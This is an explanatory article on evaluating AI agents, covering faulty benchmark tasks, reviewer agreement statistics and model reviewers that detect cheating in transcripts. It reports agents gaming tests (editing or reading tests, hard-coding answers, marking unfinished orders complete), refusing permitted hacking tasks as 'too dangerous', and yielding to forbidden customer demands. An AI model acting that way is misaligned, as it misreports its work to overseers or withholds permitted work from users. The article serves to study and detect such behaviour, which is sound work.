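The overall index score evidently didn't reflect something that matters for this work, but individual benchmark scores may have, because two models can reach the same total with different strengths. Lee broke down the index for the previous versions in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall and set a record in mathematics, but was three points behind in software engineering. If the newer versions differ in the same way, separate benchmark scores might have predicted part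 of the 17-point gap without hand grading.

The October round also had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If they count equally, one task on which one model meets every criterion and the other meets none changes the gap between their averages by 9 points. The reviewers' descriptions of what went wrong, such as the mishandled experiment, don't depend on the averages, and a prospective user can learn more from them about where to expect trouble.

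### Sound work marked as a failure

Agents also lose marks they deserve, as Benny did when he wrote 2/4 and the answer key had 1/2. Kirgis and colleagues looked for such cases in τ-Bench Airline, a customer service test from Sierra. The agent talks to a customer simulated by another language model. It can look up and change bookings in a database, and it must follow the airline's written policy. The grader then checks the result against an answer key.

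Customer service has to be reliable, so the usual measure is the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task five times out of five, written pass^5. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of five attempts that contain only successes:

pass^5 for one task = C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)

Here C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts out of n. An agent with nine successes in ten attempts gets 126/252, or 0.5. With exactly five attempts, a single failure makes the task's score 0. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

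Kirgis and colleagues used transcripts from 13 models, starting with tasks that almost no agent passed and tasks that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones. The second pattern is suspicious because a more capable agent should do better unless the answer key rewards a mistake. Two model reviewers read the transcripts of failed runs along with the policy and the answer key, and judged whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. The researchers then checked each task by hand.

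They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks:

- In nine tasks, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy. Several keys required the agent to cancel a booking that the policy said it could not cancel, so an agent that followed the rules failed.
- In eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous. One referred to a "wasted" certificate without defining it, and another never said which reservation to cancel.
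- In eight, the database, the tools or the grader was wrong. A tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price, and in another task the grader rejected correct actions because of an error in data types.

When the researchers excluded these 25 tasks, the average pass^5 across the models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They conclude that the benchmark had understated the agents' capability by about half.

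Kirgis and colleagues learned only after finishing their analysis that an Amazon team had already examined the same benchmark. The Amazon team flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were also among the 25. The two groups disagreed about nine tasks, so the exact count is debatable, but both found about half the benchmark faulty.

### What exclusion does to the difficulty

The reason to believe that these agents deserved a higher score is the faults that reviewers found in the transcripts and answer keys. The doubling of the score is weaker evidence, because removing tasks that nearly every agent fails raises the average whether those tasks are faulty or merely hard. The 50 tasks count equally, so if the average is 20.8% on all of them and 40.0% on the 25 that remain, it was about 1.6% on the 25 that the researchers removed.

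A faulty task may still be difficult for the agents after somebody corrects its answer key. Their average on all 50 tasks could be anywhere from about 20%, if they failed every repaired task, to about 70%, if they passed every one. The 40.0% is the right estimate only if the repaired tasks are as hard as the others. To find out, an evaluator would have to repair the tasks and mark the runs again, or rerun the agents where the fault had changed the conversation.

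The search could also find only errors that lowered scores. The reviewers had instructions to stop if a run had passed, so they could not have found a task whose answer key accepts bad work. If other errors raise scores, correcting only those that lower them makes the corrected score too high.

Even on the 25 sound tasks, agents with similar scores failed in different ways. In 13 of these tasks, the simulated customer presses for something the policy forbids, such as an undeserved refund. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. An airline would want to know this before choosing between them, because customers who learn that the agent gives in will keep pushing.

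τ-Bench is one of several cases that Kirgis and colleagues collected of scores that were too low:

- A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks for agents, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance.
- CORE-Bench accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, which led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.
- Researchers at Transluce improved results on a cybersecurity test by 10% simply by installing Python packages that the standard set-up lacked.
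- Evaluators at AISI found that a model had refused some cybersecurity tasks or stopped engaging with them, and that the score counted this as inability.

A refusal is a failure for a customer who wants the work done, but it doesn't show a safety evaluator whether the model could do it.

### Faulty tests in coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified still had many such problems, though it was meant to exclude them. To create it, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, then kept 500. OpenAI found the remaining problems when it later examined the tasks that its models still failed.

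The later audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They judged that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for a very capable person or model.

More than half of these faults were what OpenAI calls narrow tests, which require one particular way of writing the solution. An example is the task whose tests require a function called `get_annotation`. The bug report is a request to make a diagram-drawing tool use the type labels in Python code, and it doesn't mention that name. A working repair that gives its function another name fails before the tests check what it does.

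Other tests checked for things the task description didn't ask for. In one task from SymPy, a mathematics package, the original programmer had fixed three problems in a function at once. The description given to the agent covered only one of them, but the tests checked all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the problem they had been told about and then failed because of the other two.

These 138 tasks were the ones a strong model had trouble with, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 faulty tasks, or about 16% of the 500. The real share may be higher, because nobody audited the other 362 in this round.

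Such tests also favour memorisation, as the `edit_only` task did. The same test can wrongly fail an agent that chooses its own function name and wrongly pass an agent that remembers the official one.

OpenAI found similar problems in SWE-bench Pro, where the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. In one review of the flagged tasks, models investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a second review, five software engineers read each task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

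The engineers found that 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks had tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete repair could pass. Model reviewers and the researcher put the figure at 4.1%. The other main faults were overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions, which tend to make good work fail.

Models can therefore still pass broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, yet the best model passed 80.3%, so at least 10 points of its score must have come from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be incomplete repairs that weak tests let through, and others may be good repairs that happened to fit a strict test. The score doesn't distinguish between the two, so an evaluator can't correct it by adding or subtracting 30 points.

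### Two audits that seem to disagree

METR and OpenAI both studied SWE-bench Verified, and their findings on false failures look hard to reconcile. METR assumed that the maintainers would reject any change the grader had failed. To test this, it had them review 31 failed changes covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the grader had rejected a valid repair. By OpenAI's figures, at least 16% of tasks have faulty tests or descriptions.

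The two audits counted different things. A narrow test wrongly fails a repair only when the repair is good but takes a form the test doesn't expect, and many failed repairs are actually wrong. The maintainers also applied a higher standard than the tests did, so if a working repair failed a test only because of its function name, they might still reject it as badly written. METR's 27 tasks were not a random sample, and they came from three projects, none of which supplied the faulty tasks that OpenAI describes in detail.

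The gap between the maintainers and the grader would be smaller if the maintainers would have accepted more of the changes that failed the grader. METR found similar results when it corrected for the one case in 27. If the maintainers would instead have accepted one failed change in ten, the raw acceptance rate would rise by roughly 4 points, because about 42% of all attempts failed the grader. The adjusted rate would rise by roughly 6 points, reducing the gap from 24 points to about 18.

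## How far do human reviewers agree?

The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted. The two groups that audited τ-Bench Airline disagreed about nine of its 50 tasks. The result of an inspection therefore depends partly on who does it, and an evaluator can measure this effect by having several people judge the same work separately.

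### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two reviewers give the same label. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the other, as it usually is when reviewers search transcripts for cheating. Suppose reviewers A and B read the same 100 transcripts:

| | B flags | B doesn't flag |
|---|---|---|
| **A flags** | 4 | 3 |
| **A doesn't flag** | 3 | 90 |

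Reviewers A and B agree on 94 of 100 transcripts, only one more than if B had read none of them and flagged nothing.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement. The other term, pₑ, is the agreement to expect if each reviewer flagged as many transcripts as before but picked them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. A and B each flag 7% of the transcripts, so by chance they would both flag 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.49% and both leave 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.49% unflagged. That makes pₑ = 0.8698, and

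κ = (0.94 − 0.8698) / (1 − 0.8698) ≈ 0.54

The reviewer who flags nothing gets a kappa of 0.

Kappa is much lower than 94% because cheating is rare in this sample. A and B would agree on 87% of the transcripts by chance, and their six disagreements take away almost half of the remaining 13 points. If they had both flagged the same 47 transcripts, left another 47 unflagged and disagreed on six, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.88. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* calls this effect a paradox, because kappa can be low even when reviewers agree on nearly everything.

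Some statisticians consider the correction unfair. As *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains, two reviewers may agree on most cases because they correctly recognise that most cases are alike, and the formula counts that agreement as chance. In a search for cheating, though, the low kappa reflects a real problem, because A and B agree on only 4 of the 10 transcripts that either flagged. The disagreement would not affect the reported cheating rate, which is 7% for both reviewers, but it would affect which individual passes an evaluator strikes out. Evaluators should publish all four counts with kappa so that readers can judge the labels for either use.

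Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of reviewers, even if some marks are missing, and it can count the gap between an A and a D as larger than the gap between an A and a B:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between marks for the same piece of work, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two marks in the whole collection. Alpha is 1 if reviewers agree perfectly and about 0 if their marks are unrelated to which piece they are marking. By convention, researchers rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8.

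Suppose two reviewers score three essays out of 5. They give the first essay 5 and 5, the second 3 and 3, and the third 1 and 2. If disagreement is the squared gap between two scores, Dₒ is 1/3, Dₑ is about 5.13, and alpha is 0.94. Now suppose the scores are 5 and 5, 5 and 4, and 4 and 4. The reviewers still differ by one point on one essay, but Dₑ falls to 0.6 and alpha to 0.44. A low alpha can therefore mean that the reviewers are inconsistent, or that the pieces of work are too similar to tell apart.

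### Twenty-eight graders and one rubric

Messer, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, tested how consistently 28 students at King's College London marked first-year Java assignments. The graders ranged from third-year undergraduates to PhD students. All had at least three years' programming experience, but 21 had never marked before, as is typical of graders at the university.

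The researchers divided the graders into seven groups of four, and everyone in a group marked the same 40 submissions. Each submission extended a predator-prey simulation with species and features the students chose. The graders used the original course's rubric and gave letter grades from F to A++ for correctness, code elegance, readability and documentation.

| | Average alpha | Average AC₂ | Average change when marking the same work again |
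|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.220 | 0.629 | 1.79 steps |
| Code elegance | 0.099 | 0.592 | 1.25 steps |
| Readability | 0.046 | 0.638 | 1.36 steps |
| Documentation | 0.055 | 0.596 | 1.57 steps |

No group reached an alpha of 0.667 on any of the four qualities, and the highest was 0.45, for correctness. Only about 10% of submissions got less than a B−, so the grades were close together, which lowers alpha as it did for the second set of essays. The table therefore includes Gwet's AC₂, a measure designed to be less affected when one grade dominates. AC₂ is much higher than alpha, so the closeness of the grades probably explains part of the low alphas, but the AC₂ averages are also below 0.667.

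The four graders gave one program a D, a C−, a B+ and an A+ for correctness. The program completed the basic tasks and some of the optional ones, but it opened three windows, including one that did nothing. The two who gave low grades pointed to the extra windows, while the other two gave more weight to the features that worked. Researchers who study medical examinations call strict examiners hawks and lenient ones doves.

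Another submission got two Fs, an A and an A+, but this disagreement came partly from a mistake by the researchers. While removing students' names, they had accidentally added files that stopped some programs from compiling. They told the graders to delete the files and mark those programs again, but some graders may not have done so.

Each grader also marked one submission twice, in batches two weeks apart. Six noticed the repetition. Of the other 22, only one gave the same four grades both times, although 24 of the 28 graders said in interviews that they had marked consistently. This count overstates the inconsistency, because even a change from A to A− on one quality counts as a failure to repeat the marks. Grades changed by one to two steps on average, which is a better measure. One repeated submission is too little to judge any individual grader.

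The study covers one course with a fairly general rubric and mostly inexperienced graders, whose marks had no consequences for students. More experience might not have improved agreement much, since graders with a year's experience agreed with one another no better than beginners did. The more experienced graders were more consistent when they marked the same work again, but there were few of them.

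### Human marks as the standard of truth

Messer and colleagues had hoped to collect human marks to use as a gold standard for testing automated graders, but they now doubt that such a standard exists. They also reject the argument that an automated grader is good enough if its marks fall within the human range, because with a range this wide almost any grader would qualify.

Errors in human labels also limit how good any other reviewer can appear. Suppose a person labels transcripts on a yes-or-no question and is right 85% of the time. A flawless reviewer would then match only 85% of the labels. Two people who are each right 85% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of cases, so reviewers who agree about 75% of the time can still be fairly good. Higher agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are right, because two people who learned the same misleading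 rule will make the same mistakes.

Averaging several people's marks gives a more stable result. If one marker's reliability is r, a standard formula from test theory gives the reliability of the average of k markers:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is the study's 0.22 for correctness, the average of two markers' scores has an estimated reliability of 0.36, and the average of four has 0.53. Reaching 0.80 would take 14 markers. These estimates are rough because alpha isn't exactly the kind of reliability the formula requires, but they suggest that adding a second marker wouldn't make such an inconsistent procedure reliable. Averaging also doesn't remove any bias that all the markers share, such as a dislike of long functions.

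METR's adjustment for its maintainers' inconsistency keeps an evaluator from attributing every rejection to flaws in the models' work, but it doesn't make any single verdict more reliable.

### What brings reviewers closer together

Many courses use a rubric to try to make marking consistent. Jönsson and Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics, and Messer and colleagues summarise their findings along with other research on marking. Rubrics can make marks more reliable if they score separate qualities, are specific to the topic, and come with worked examples or training for the markers.

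The rubric at King's scored separate qualities but used vague wording. A program deserved a C for correctness if it worked on most inputs and a D if it failed on some, so many programs fit both descriptions. The grades in the middle of the scale were the least consistent.

A more detailed rubric alone may not be enough to make reviewers agree. Passonneau and colleagues found that when four teaching assistants marked physics lab reports with a detailed rubric, their marks didn't correlate with those trained raters later gave the same reports. Jönsson, Balan and Hartell found that, in both English and mathematics, teachers agreed only slightly more when they scored separate qualities than when they gave one overall judgement. The researchers concluded that attempts to achieve consistent grading are probably futile.

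The evidence for training and worked examples is more encouraging, though it comes from small studies. Borela and Roy ran a rubric workshop for teaching assistants and found that grades varied less afterwards. This shows better agreement only if the assistants were marking comparable work, since grades would also vary less if every student got a B. Willey and Gardner had engineering tutors mark two assignments from earlier years as benchmarks, then discuss and re-mark work in small groups. The tutors' marks became more consistent, but the study doesn't show which of these steps was responsible. Students still complained of inconsistency, partly because tutors gave feedback in different ways.

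Software can also help graders agree. Ahoniemi and colleagues built a marking tool with a rubric and ready-made comments, similar to the buttons used at Karlsruhe. The most lenient grader differed significantly from two stricter ones when graders used paper, but no significant differences remained when they used the tool, although this doesn't prove that their standards were the same.

Checking one's own marks seems to help less. Twenty of the graders at King's reviewed their grades, many only briefly, and the researchers saw no overall improvement in consistency. A marker's standard may also change with experience. In clinical examinations of about 10,000 candidates, McManus and colleagues found that more experienced examiners tended to be stricter.

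In double marking, a second person marks the same work, sometimes after seeing the first mark. A second marker who has seen the first mark may agree out of deference, so only blind marking, in which the first mark is hidden, tests whether two people reach the same judgement independently. The markers can then discuss their differences or ask a third person to decide, which is called adjudication.

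Double marking suits the search for rare events because few cases need a second look. A and B would have to re-examine only the 10 transcripts that either of them flagged. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many cases they both missed. B flagged 4 of A's 7 cases, so B seems to find about 57% of cases. If B's own 7 flags are 57% of the total, there are about 12 cases, including about two that neither reviewer flagged. This assumes that every flag is correct and that the reviewers miss cases independently. Both reviewers are likely to miss a well-hidden shortcut, so the true number is probably higher.

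### Expert agreement on research proposals

Experts can also disagree about work in their own field. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. To create it, ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 model-written proposals from 1 to 5, using a detailed rubric with an example proposal. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner.

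The main measure of agreement was how often a researcher preferred the same one of two proposals as the researchers in the other discussion pair. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

| Preferences compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, averaged with the partner's score instead of discussed | 57% |
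| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

The researchers agreed barely more often than chance when working alone, and discussion by itself didn't help. They agreed clearly more often than chance only on preferences they held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues conclude that discussion adds information that averaging doesn't. However, the 59% and the 68% each come from fewer than 80 comparisons, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

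The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals, each chosen because one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with that researcher's preference 77% of the time. The figure would have ranged from 70% to 82% if Baig and colleagues had made different random choices about which pairs to drop. Selecting clear cases is a sensible way to build a test, but it makes the 77% a poor guide to how well experts agree on ordinary proposals, many of which are closer in quality. Baig and colleagues describe the figure as an estimate of human accuracy, but it measures agreement between people, because nobody carried out the projects to see which were worth doing.

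They also recorded the discussions and had a language model sort 129 disagreements by main cause. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. Better preparation might prevent these cases, about a third of the total. Another 23% came from different expectations about, for example, whether a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views on how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count. A rubric could set the weight of each quality, but the researchers would then be applying the rubric writer's priorities.

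A reader of the version of *TASTE* posted on the forum LessWrong objected that about ten minutes per proposal is too little to form a considered opinion. The estimate fits the timetable, which gave researchers 90 minutes to score 15 proposals alone and 60 minutes to discuss them. More time would probably reduce misreading, but it is less likely to settle disagreements about what matters.

### Agreement on facts and agreement on quality

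After correcting for chance, agreement was higher on τ-Bench Airline, where reviewers judged whether each task was faulty. Kirgis and colleagues agreed with the Amazon team on 41 of the 50 tasks (82%). Each team flagged about half the tasks, so chance agreement was 50% and kappa was 0.64. Reviewers A and B had a lower kappa of 0.54, although they agreed on 94%.

Reviewers could agree more easily here because comparing the answer key with the airline's written policy often settled the matter. Some of the disagreements may have been oversights. Kirgis and colleagues list two tasks whose answer keys give the customer a certificate that the policy doesn't allow, and the Amazon team flagged only one of them.

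Whether the agent opened the answer file is also a question of fact. A reviewer who says it did can point to the command, and a colleague who missed the command will probably change their mind. Reviewers have no such evidence for whether code is elegant, and two people who have read every line can still disagree.

Many questions combine the two. In the most consistent group at King's, all four graders agreed on the correctness grade for only two submissions, one that contained only the supplied template and one that didn't run. Another submission also contained only the template, but three graders gave it an F and the fourth gave it a D−, despite having given the first template-only submission an F. All of them could see that the student had done nothing, but they still differed about the grade. In the dispute over the three windows, the graders also differed over how heavily to penalise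 them.

Evaluators can therefore get more consistent labels by asking about the facts first and asking for the judgement separately. Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a broad question, reading transcripts to find the cases that cause confusion, and then turning the question into a list of specific conditions. CAISI has its model reviewers cite the message numbers that support each finding, so that people can check each finding. It also used disagreements between these reviewers to find and rewrite unclear rules. The same methods should work with human reviewers.

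Reviewers may end up agreeing about something unimportant. They could count the comments in a program almost perfectly, but a program can have many comments and still be badly documented. Jönsson and Svingby warn that narrowing an open-ended assessment to make marks reliable can make it less valid.

Reviewers sometimes disagree about what a mark should reward. Messer and colleagues describe a study by Henderson and colleagues in which 30 instructors marked solutions to an exam problem. Comparing two of the solutions meant weighing good reasoning against a correct result. Twelve instructors gave the first a higher mark, 13 gave the second a higher mark, and five marked them equally. Closer reading wouldn't have resolved this disagreement. AI evaluators face the same choice, so they have to decide what a pass should show before asking reviewers whether an agent earned it.

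### What to tell the reviewers

Evaluators differ in how much they tell their reviewers about the work. METR told maintainers that the changes had passed the tests but didn't say who wrote the changes. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes giving model reviewers the original score and the intended solution. Kirgis and colleagues write that they withheld each run's result from their model reviewers. But the reviewers' first instruction was to check that the run had failed, so they weren't truly blind to the result.

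Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision more harshly if it turned out badly, even when nobody could have foreseen the result. Suppose an agent deletes an old backup to free disk space. Reviewers may call this resourceful if they know that the run succeeded and reckless if they know that it failed, although the risk was the same.

Telling reviewers which runs failed would also undermine research on why agents fail. They may look harder for carelessness in those runs, and the evaluator will then find that runs labelled careless fail more often. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing how often a label occurs among successes and among failures. Reviewers don't need to know the outcomes for this comparison, because the evaluator can add them after the labelling.

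Reviewers can't decide whether a shortcut caused a pass without knowing that the agent passed. CAISI began supplying the score because its model reviewers had trouble telling from the transcript whether the agent had succeeded. It added the intended solution because they kept flagging legitimate solutions as unintended. But a reviewer who is given the intended solution may start to treat it as the only right answer, as the aide did with Benny's answer key, and reject a valid approach that nobody had anticipated.

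Telling METR's maintainers that the tests had passed made the exercise more realistic, but it may also have made them trust the code too much or pay more attention to style. METR didn't have other maintainers review the same changes without this information, so the size and direction of any effect are unknown. Hiding the author protects against prejudice for or against AI-written code only if reviewers can't recognise such code.

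An evaluator can get most of the benefits of both approaches by reviewing in two stages. The reviewer first receives the full instructions and the transcript, records what the agent did, and judges its conduct. The evaluator then reveals the score and the intended solution and asks the reviewer whether a shortcut produced the pass. If the evaluator keeps both sets of answers, others can see which judgements changed once the reviewer knew the result.

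## Can language models do the reviewing?

Evaluators usually have far more transcripts than people can read. A single exercise at AISI produced 6,390. Many evaluators therefore use model reviewers, language models that read transcripts or finished work and label what they find. Model reviewers make mistakes, so an evaluator has to measure how often the labels are wrong before relying on them.

### How CAISI's review tool works

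CAISI sends each transcript to three model reviewers with the same prompt, which contains:

- a rubric listing the known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and an "other" category for anything new;
- the transcript;
- the original score and the intended solution.

A reviewer returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers for each kind of cheating it finds. It can also mark that the cheating led directly to a pass. The tool averages the reviewers' confidences, and CAISI's published rates count only cases with an average of 5 or more.

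Suppose three reviewers give confidences of 9, 7 and 2 that an agent looked up the answer. The average is 6, so the case counts. If they give 9, 2 and 1, the average is 4 and the case doesn't count, although one reviewer reported being almost certain. Averaging protects against one reviewer's mistake, but it can also miss a problem that only one reviewer found.

CAISI began with deliberately "overzealous" reviewers. It might ask them to flag every internet search, or every pass that differed from the intended solution. People then read the flagged cases and narrowed the rubric. Starting too broad makes sense because people can remove false alarms when they read the flagged cases, but they never see the cases the reviewer failed to flag.

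Clearer rules for the agents also reduced false alarms. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench told agents not to look up "any additional information" about a weakness, but CAISI did not object to agents downloading the program's source code. A reviewer that applied the old rule literally would have flagged those downloads.

### Building and checking a model reviewer

Researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations have turned such experience into a general procedure. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, recommend that evaluators:

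1. decide what they want to learn from the transcripts;
2. collect the transcripts in a database and remove incomplete runs;
3. read some of them;
4. turn the general question into specific signs to look for;
5. write the reviewer's rubric and instructions, and try them on small batches;
6. compare the reviewer's labels with human labels;
7. use the results, for example to repair a task or compare models.

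Dubois and colleagues' running example began with agents that did worse than expected on hacking puzzles. The researchers read some of the low-scoring runs and found agents refusing steps as "too dangerous". A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed refusals worded differently, so they wrote a rubric with four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. In early trials, the reviewer sometimes carried on with the agent's task instead of judging the transcript, so they advise telling it explicitly that its job is to grade. They also advise asking it to explain its judgment before giving a label and to provide the relevant passage, because reviewers sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript.

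The sample used to compare the reviewer's labels with human labels should include passes and failures, every category in the rubric, and cases where the reviewer was unsure. It should also include transcripts the reviewer didn't flag, so that people can find what it misses. Ideally, the people labelling the sample don't know the reviewer's labels or what the researchers expect to find. One careful person may be enough to settle a question of fact, but several should judge a question of quality. The comparison should be repeated for each new model, even if the rubric stays the same.

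Researchers should hold back some human labels until the rubric is final. In the refusal example, the reviewer agreed with the human label on 99.0% of transcripts. The researchers then studied the results, widened the definition of one category and compared the reviewer with the same labels again. The second comparison doesn't measure how well the new rubric works on unfamiliar transcripts, because the researchers had already used those labels to improve it. The guide also names GPT-5 as the reviewer but gives the 99.0% for Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model passed the check.

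### Why many flags are false alarms

Three measures describe a reviewer's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags. Specificity is the share of clean transcripts it leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of its flags that are real cases.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain a shortcut, and the reviewer has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. It would flag 18 of the 20 transcripts with shortcuts and about 20 of the 980 clean ones.

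| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No shortcut | about 20 | about 960 | 980 |
| Total | about 38 | about 962 | 1,000 |

The reviewer labels almost 98% of the transcripts correctly, but only 18 of its about 38 flags are correct, a precision of 48%. Because most transcripts are clean, even a low error rate on them produces more false alarms than correct flags. If 200 of the transcripts contained shortcuts, the same reviewer would have a precision of 92%.

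Failing every flagged run would therefore penalize more honest runs than dishonest ones. A person who reads the 38 flagged transcripts can clear the honest ones but won't find the two cases the reviewer missed.

Real reviewers can be less accurate than this. To test them, METR (2025) built MALT, a collection of transcripts from 10,919 runs, and people checked the labels on 2,690 of those runs. The best reviewers caught 80 to 90% of the bad runs while flagging 5% of the clean ones. At those rates, a reviewer would flag about 66 of the 1,000 transcripts above, and only about one in four flags would be correct. METR considers such reviewers useful if people have time to check the false alarms.

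### Estimating the true rate

An evaluator who only wants to know how common cheating is can correct the flagged share without reading every flag. Let p be the share of transcripts flagged, θ the true share with cheating, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The flags consist of real cases that the reviewer catches and clean transcripts that it flags by mistake:

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

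Solving for θ gives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, p is 0.0376, so θ = 0.0176 / 0.88 = 0.02, the true rate of 2%.

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels, and when cheating is rare, a small error in specificity can greatly change the corrected rate. If the evaluator believed the specificity was 97% instead of 98%, the corrected rate would fall from 2% to 0.9%. At 96%, it would be negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model to judge whether recommended products were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, specificity was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

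Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include this uncertainty. If the reviewer reads n transcripts, and people have labelled m₀ clean transcripts and m₁ with cheating to measure its accuracy, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)

With 100 clean transcripts and 50 with cheating, the standard error in the example is 1.7 percentage points, almost as large as the 2% estimate itself. Labelling 1,000 clean transcripts instead of 100 would halve the standard error, while labelling another 50 with cheating would hardly change it. This is easy to overlook because an evaluator testing a cheating detector wants to collect examples of cheating. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot batch of each type, then adding more of whichever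 type would reduce the uncertainty most.

The correction also assumes that the reviewer is as accurate on the new transcripts as on those it was tested on. Suppose agent X cheats in 2% of its runs and agent Y in 1%, but Y's transcripts are messier, so the reviewer's specificity is 98% for X and only 96% for Y. It flags 3.8% of X's runs and 4.9% of Y's. If the evaluator measured the reviewer's accuracy on X alone and used it for both, the corrected rates would be 2% for X and about 3% for Y, reversing their true order.

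Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two models answered biology questions, and other models judged the answers. One judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for one model's answers but only 1.09 for the other's, where 1 is no better than chance. Applying the same correction to both models led to a comparison that confidently favoured the less accurate one. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each model before comparing the models, but this requires some of the labelling that the correction was meant to save.

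Researchers sometimes lack labels for some groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points, and applied the correction with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. It used the same error rates for pairs in which people had written both comments, although it had no human labels for those pairs, and it acknowledges that this assumption is untested.

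Even a perfect correction wouldn't identify which passes to strike out. The judge in the catalogue study got 24 labels wrong, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other. Because these errors partly cancelled, its overall rate was off by only 4 percentage points.

### Model reviewers against hidden tests

Hidden tests are an alternative to model reviewers for catching overfitted programs. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared the two methods in *EvilGenie*. They gave coding agents 154 contest problems in a workspace where the agents could read and edit the tests, but hid up to ten tests per problem. Model reviewers saw each problem and the final code, but not the transcript. People then checked the submissions that any method had flagged.

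Two of the agents produced 308 submissions, with 12 confirmed cases of tampering or hard-coded answers. On problems with clear correct answers, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes as reviewers, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. The hidden tests wrongly flagged some honest programs that were too slow or mishandled an unusual input. They also passed three programs that used a partial method, because the tests covered too few kinds of input. Gabor and colleagues conclude that hidden tests added little to the model reviewers.

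The evidence for this is weaker than the total of 308 submissions suggests. The reported rates imply that only about four of the confirmed cases came from the clear problems. The others came from nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers, where it was often debatable whether the agent had cheated. People also didn't read every unflagged submission, so a shortcut that none of the methods flagged wouldn't count as a miss.

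Across all the problems, GPT-5 missed two of the 12 cases and flagged 1% of the clean submissions. Gabor and colleagues compare this with METR's evaluation of GPT-5 on more complex tasks, where the model reviewer missed the same share of cases but flagged 4.6% of the clean runs. METR found 18 real cases in 789 runs, so a reviewer with those error rates would flag about 50 runs, including 15 of the real cases.

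### Honest failures and unfamiliar tricks

A reviewer also has to distinguish cheating from ordinary mistakes, which can produce the same undeserved score. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) tested this with a task in which an agent matched orders to delivery records. The agent's visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could raise this score by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking them complete without doing the work. A program labelled each run by replaying it, so the labels didn't depend on a person's or model's judgement.

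A small Llama model made 60 attempts at the task, including 14 with attempted cheating and 35 honest failures.

| Reviewer | Cheating attempts caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to look for the two tricks | 13 | 20 |
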